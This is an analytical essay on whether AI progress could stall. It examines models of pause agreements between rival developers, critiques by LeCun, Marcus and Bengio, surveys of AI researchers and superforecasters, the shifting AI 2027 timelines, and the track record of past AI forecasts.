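A pause, or a common limit that developers had reached, would stall progress for as long as it held. Compute floors would slow progress to about a third of its former speed under Gan's assumptions, because they would leave 5% of compute for capability research, compared with half in his full-speed scenario. A rule that developers use only older models for their own research would also remove one reason to keep new models secret, because developers couldn't use the new models to speed up that research.

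The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with it. Nvidia sells chips that a slowdown might make less valuable. The most common strategic objection is that a country that restrains its own companies could lose its lead to a rival that doesn't. Gan takes this objection seriously, and in his model a rival overtakes a leader that slows down too much.

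Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could be dangerous, but objects that limiting access lets a few companies decide who can do frontier research and what the public can see of it. He thinks more researchers could find more mistakes, so he wants a publicly supported research centre with enough compute to work near the frontier. He argues from the history of the internet and offers no data. His case applies more to restricted release than to slower training, because a company could slow down and still publish more.

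Others doubt that the companies mean it. Less than two months after Amodei's essay, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That doesn't prove bad faith, since most of the period METR measured was before the essay, and Anthropic had asked for coordination because it didn't want to slow down alone. Hindustan Times raises the practical question of whether a listed company such as Anthropic, or developers of open-weight models, would accept a shared cap.

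### Whether few developers make agreement easier

Companies should find it easier to agree on a pause if only a few need to take part. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites older international relations research which found that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and have a lot at stake together. Every ECI record since 2023 has come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so an agreement could start with those three. But other developers are only months behind, so the agreement would soon have to include them.

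Gan models two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower's capability, $F_B$, grows in two ways:

$$\dot F_B = \text{own research} + \delta\,(F-F_B)$$

The second term is diffusion, the knowledge that spreads from the leader. With $\delta$ at about 0.106, diffusion closes roughly a tenth of the gap each month, and at first it accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower gains less from diffusion as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch up rather than six. A leader could therefore pause alone for a while without losing its lead.

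A mutual pause gets harder to sustain with time. Both countries keep adding compute, so the longer the pause had lasted, the faster a country that secretly resumed training would reach the frozen frontier. After two years, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months. The other side would have less time to react, so it would need closer monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, the monitoring becomes too expensive to be worthwhile after 18.9 months. If it cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would never be worthwhile. For comparison, the AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause.

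The result is less encouraging when the rivals are closely matched. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The leading AI companies are nearer to this case than to Gan's main example. An agreement is easier to negotiate because there are few of them, but more tempting to break because they are so close together. Gan assumed the payoffs and wrote the model for governments, so the exact number of months doesn't apply to companies, though the effect of growing compute probably does.

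Inspectors would have to see the kind of information that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment, without passing it on to competitors. METR's investigation is a partial precedent, because its staff saw private data on training, compute and unreleased models and published only what the company allowed. But the investigation lasted eleven weeks and covered only one company, which had invited METR in.

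## What experts and forecasters expect

Few forecasters directly predict an AI winter, a stall or an end to AI progress. Many researchers doubt that present methods will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but they could still expect AI to improve for decades.

### LeCun on language models

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta before founding his own company, thinks large language models (LLMs) are the wrong design for human-level intelligence. Landymore reports in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* that LeCun believes truly advanced AI will need world models that learn from physical data instead of just language. One of his reasons is that text leaves out most of what people know about their surroundings. He has often pointed out that a four-year-old has taken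 in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest LLMs have from text.

In 2023 LeCun also argued that errors accumulate as a language model writes. Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer off course for good. An answer of $n$ tokens then stays on course with probability

$$(1-e)^n$$

If $e$ is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 10,000 tokens has almost none.

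This argument has held up poorly because it assumes that a model can't notice and correct its mistakes. Reasoning models often do, and their scores on hard problems rise when they write more steps. The argument about physical knowledge is harder to dismiss. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is some evidence against LeCun, though the test's puzzles are far simpler than a real kitchen or street. An LLM-based system that learned new physical tasks as quickly as people do would be stronger evidence.

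Even if LeCun is right, LLMs could continue to improve at mathematics and programming for years. He predicts a ceiling for LLMs, and a different kind of system might be ready before they reach it.

### Marcus on reliability

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is more concerned with reliability. In his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he argued that deep learning works best when rough results are good enough and the stakes are low. Networks can do well on familiar problems and fail on slightly unusual ones, and he doubts that more data and compute will fix this. He wants to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit rules.

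Driverless cars show why this could matter. Driving consists of many smaller tasks, and failing at any one of them can cause an accident. If a job has 50 parts and a system does each correctly 99% of the time, it completes the whole job only about 61% of the time, so the system can seem nearly ready for years.

The best reply is that AI always looks unreliable because people pay most attention to the tasks it has only just learned to do. Its performance on any particular task usually keeps improving after that. In informal tests, an early version of GPT-3 correctly sorted at most two of 50 lists of ten numbers, while by 2023 ChatGPT sorted five out of five. Five lists is a very small sample, but hardly anyone now worries about whether a frontier model can sort numbers.

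The title of Marcus's essay was wrong as a forecast, because GPT-4 came out a year later and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by about 40 points since then. His worry about reliability has held up better. On OpenAI's own research tasks, the agents' 80% time horizon has barely moved while their 50% horizon has grown quickly. His case would be much weaker if the two horizons started to grow equally fast. Developers could also overcome the problem partly in the way he recommends, by combining neural networks with explicit logic, as a model that checks its proofs in Lean already does.

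### Bengio on an obstacle nobody has foreseen

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told *The Guardian* there was "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", meaning some difficulty that researchers don't foresee and can't solve quickly. He added that this could cause a financial crash, because many investors expect progress to continue at its current pace. But Landymore quotes him as calling a stall "a minority scenario".

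Because Bengio doesn't say what the obstacle would be, nobody can refute him by solving a known problem. The main evidence against him is more time without a stall. Laplace's rule, which gave such unstable results for past winters, can put a rough number on this. If AI has gone $m$ years without a stall, the chance of $k$ more is

$$\frac{m+1}{m+k+1}$$

If we count from the image recognition contest of 2012, progress has lasted 14 years, and the rule gives a 25% chance of a stall in the next five. Counting from 2020 raises that to 42%. Neither number is a serious forecast, because the rule ignores everything else known about AI, including the trends in compute and investment. They do show that a few good years can't rule out an unknown obstacle.

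### What the surveys asked

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the fourth survey, conducted in December 2024 but not published until September 2026. AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading journals and conferences in 2023. About 10% responded, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

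Some questions were about high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts defines as AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers' combined estimate was a 50% chance that it would exist by 2042. That date was 2061 in the first survey, 2059 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

Other questions were about when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date for that was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. This gap makes little sense, because occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. AI Impacts has no clear explanation for it. Changing the wording moved the date about three times as much as eight years of AI progress did.

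A single year also doesn't show how uncertain the answers are. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range instead, such as a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential.

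In its report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025) found that 76% of respondents considered it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, there were 475 respondents, 67% from universities and 19% from companies. More than 60% thought symbolic methods would have an important role in any system that came close to human reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. This finding gives some support to Marcus's view.

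The AAAI published this only six months after the first reasoning model came out, and it isn't clear whether respondents would have counted reinforcement learning on that scale as a current approach. But researchers still have doubts. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52.4% of the 103 AI researchers polled by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. Only 19.4% were confident that existing methods were enough.

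The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses the most carefully worded question. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. To count as AGI, a commercial system had to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. It also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

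The median expert put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it does happen by then, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Combining these medians gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

### Why a late date is not a forecast of a stall

The date someone gives for AGI depends on both how fast they expect AI to improve and how much improvement they think AGI requires, so two forecasters can give the same date while disagreeing about whether progress will slow. Suppose one thinks AGI corresponds to about 527 points on the ECI and another thinks it corresponds to 200. The record in September 2026 was 167. If the first expects progress to continue at the current rate of 15 points a year, they would forecast AGI in about 2050. The second would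 give the same date only if they expected progress to slow to about 1.4 points a year, which is close to a stall.

Researchers can believe that AGI needs a breakthrough and still expect it soon. In the Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, 66% thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and 52.4% thought it needed a breakthrough, so at least 19 must have given both answers.

However, a late arrival of AGI could contribute to a winter if investors are counting on an early one. David Cahn, of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, wrote that only AGI would justify the spending proposed for the next decade. The technology analyst Benedict Evans disagreed, telling *The Guardian* that generative AI would transform search, advertising and software with or without AGI. If Evans is right, investors could give up on AGI and still have good reasons to keep buying data centres.

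### Direct forecasts of a winter or slowdown

In the spring of 2023, a researcher in AI governance put the chance of an AI winter by 2030 at 5%, defining a winter as a fall of at least half in annual global AI investment. The researcher was replying to William Eden, who expected a winter because he thought AI was too unreliable, would run short of computing power and wouldn't make enough money. The historical base rate for a period that long is higher, at about 10% if there has been one past winter and 28% if there have been three.

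The definition of a winter was strict in 2023 but would be easier to meet now. The four biggest spenders have raised their investment so quickly that halving it would take it only slightly below its level of a year earlier. If the whole industry halved its investment, that would count as a winter, even though companies would still be spending far more than in 2023.

The OECD's paper and the International AI Safety Report both treat a plateau by 2030 as plausible, but neither gives a probability. They are useful to governments, which can plan for several outcomes without knowing which is most likely, but they aren't enough for an investor to decide how worried to be.

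The Forecasting Research Institute's panel came closer to predicting a slowdown, perhaps without intending to. The institute asked about METR's 80% time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which is a doubling about every seven months, but gave only a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes

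$$\log_2(8/3.4) \approx 1.2$$

doublings. If that took until some time in 2030, each doubling would take about two and a half to just over three years.

That would be a severe slowdown. But these are medians from separate questions, so any single expert may not have expected both numbers. Some may also have hesitated to project a fast trend several years ahead. The median superforecaster expected eight hours by 2028, which implies a much milder slowdown.

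An earlier question offered the panel scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 but didn't let panelists reject all of them, so it was a poor way to detect anyone who expected a stall. Critics also objected to how the Forecasting Research Institute reported the answers, because it had asked panelists to predict the panel's later judgement rather than the outcome itself. The institute revised its report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

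### The fast forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, expects progress to speed up dramatically. Its forecasts use two milestones. The first, an automated coder, is an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The second, a superhuman AI researcher, would be worth more to the company than a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

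The group's expectations have changed several times. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色) explains that the December 2025 model put the main dates about four years later than before, partly because it allowed for power and chip shortages and delays in building data centres. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) report that the dates have since become earlier again.

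| Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | May 2031 | 一色 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028, Kokotajlo's median | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029, Kokotajlo's forecast | Lifland and colleagues |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, all the authors' forecast | Lifland and colleagues |

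The first row gives the model's result, but Daniel Kokotajlo's own median for the automated coder was already late 2029 before the April update. In April he and his colleagues mostly cited METR's faster trend and the performance of Claude Opus 4.6. By August they were less satisfied with time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

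Their preferred method now starts from how much AI speeds up a developer's software engineers. They subtract one from the speedup and assume the rest keeps doubling at regular intervals. For example, if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, it will make them five times as fast after 18 months. This method avoids the limits of METR's tasks but depends on a speedup that is hard to measure.

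The November forecast relies heavily on METR's investigation at Anthropic. METR guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the 1.9-fold acceleration there. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. But with METR's figure of a 1.4-fold acceleration for all developers, the same calculation gives about 1.3. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much.

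In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's findings and others should have changed their minds months before. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if no such system existed by the end of 2028, even without a deliberate slowdown.

Some people who take rapid AI progress seriously still think it could stall. *My AI Opinions*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a co-author of *AI 2027*, gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2034 and 75% by 2045. It defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge work jobs. Its reasons for a later date include a lack of training data at the level of top human performance, difficulty learning continuously on the job, and a shortage of compute around 2028. These are more specific than Bengio's unforeseen obstacle,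 so researchers can look for signs of them.

### How accurate past forecasts were

Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI would pass difficult tests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters about future developments. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of the gold-medal result it achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). One surprise doesn't prove bad judgement, because events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times, but later forecasts have also underestimated progress.

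On 8 May 2026, before the panel's survey had closed, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, nearly the panel's median forecast for the end of the year. Mathematics may provide another example. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a median chance of 60% that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave no more than 30%. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, and if the proof that Anthropic's mathematician presented in November 2026 holds up, the event happened fourteen years before the deadline.

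Predictions that hardware would reach its limits have also been premature. At the end of 2019, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus gave a 58% chance that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would end by 2025. By early 2023, that looked very unlikely.

Company leaders have more often predicted faster progress than occurred. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and judged four wrong. Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fourth wrong prediction, about AI replacing radiologists, came from Geoffrey Hinton, an academic pioneer of neural networks. The only correct prediction was about an Olympiad gold medal.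 The site chooses the most prominent predictions, so its 20% success rate can't represent forecasts in general.

*AI 2027* also predicted that METR's 80% time horizon would grow faster than it did. METR's May figure for Claude Mythos Preview is almost an hour short of the scenario's four hours, so the delay was longer than Naam's account suggests, though probably still a matter of months.

Most of the forecasts that underestimated AI progress were about tests, while several that overestimated it were about work. AI can pass an exam if it is capable enough, but to replace radiologists it must also be reliable, and employers must be willing to change how they work. A forecaster who expected AI to replace workers too soon may therefore still be right that the ECI will keep rising.

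### Forecasters with something to gain

People who work for frontier developers know more about unreleased models, but they can gain if investors and customers expect rapid progress. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged people to be suspicious of her views on AI because the company pays her.

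Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at frontier developers. The difference could come from private information, financial interest or the kind of person who chooses each job, and 25 interviews can't separate these explanations. Murphy and colleagues similarly found that most of their panel's forecasts fell far short of developers' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

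Large surveys may have the opposite bias. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few people from frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws names from. Two-thirds of the AAAI's respondents were academics, who can't easily afford to work on the largest models and may hope for more funding for other methods. LeCun's company will also benefit if investors conclude that LLMs have reached their limits.

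The AI Futures Project doesn't sell AI models, and Kokotajlo left OpenAI before he helped write *AI 2027*. But the project's November forecast still depends on a developer's own data, which it gets through METR's investigation at Anthropic.
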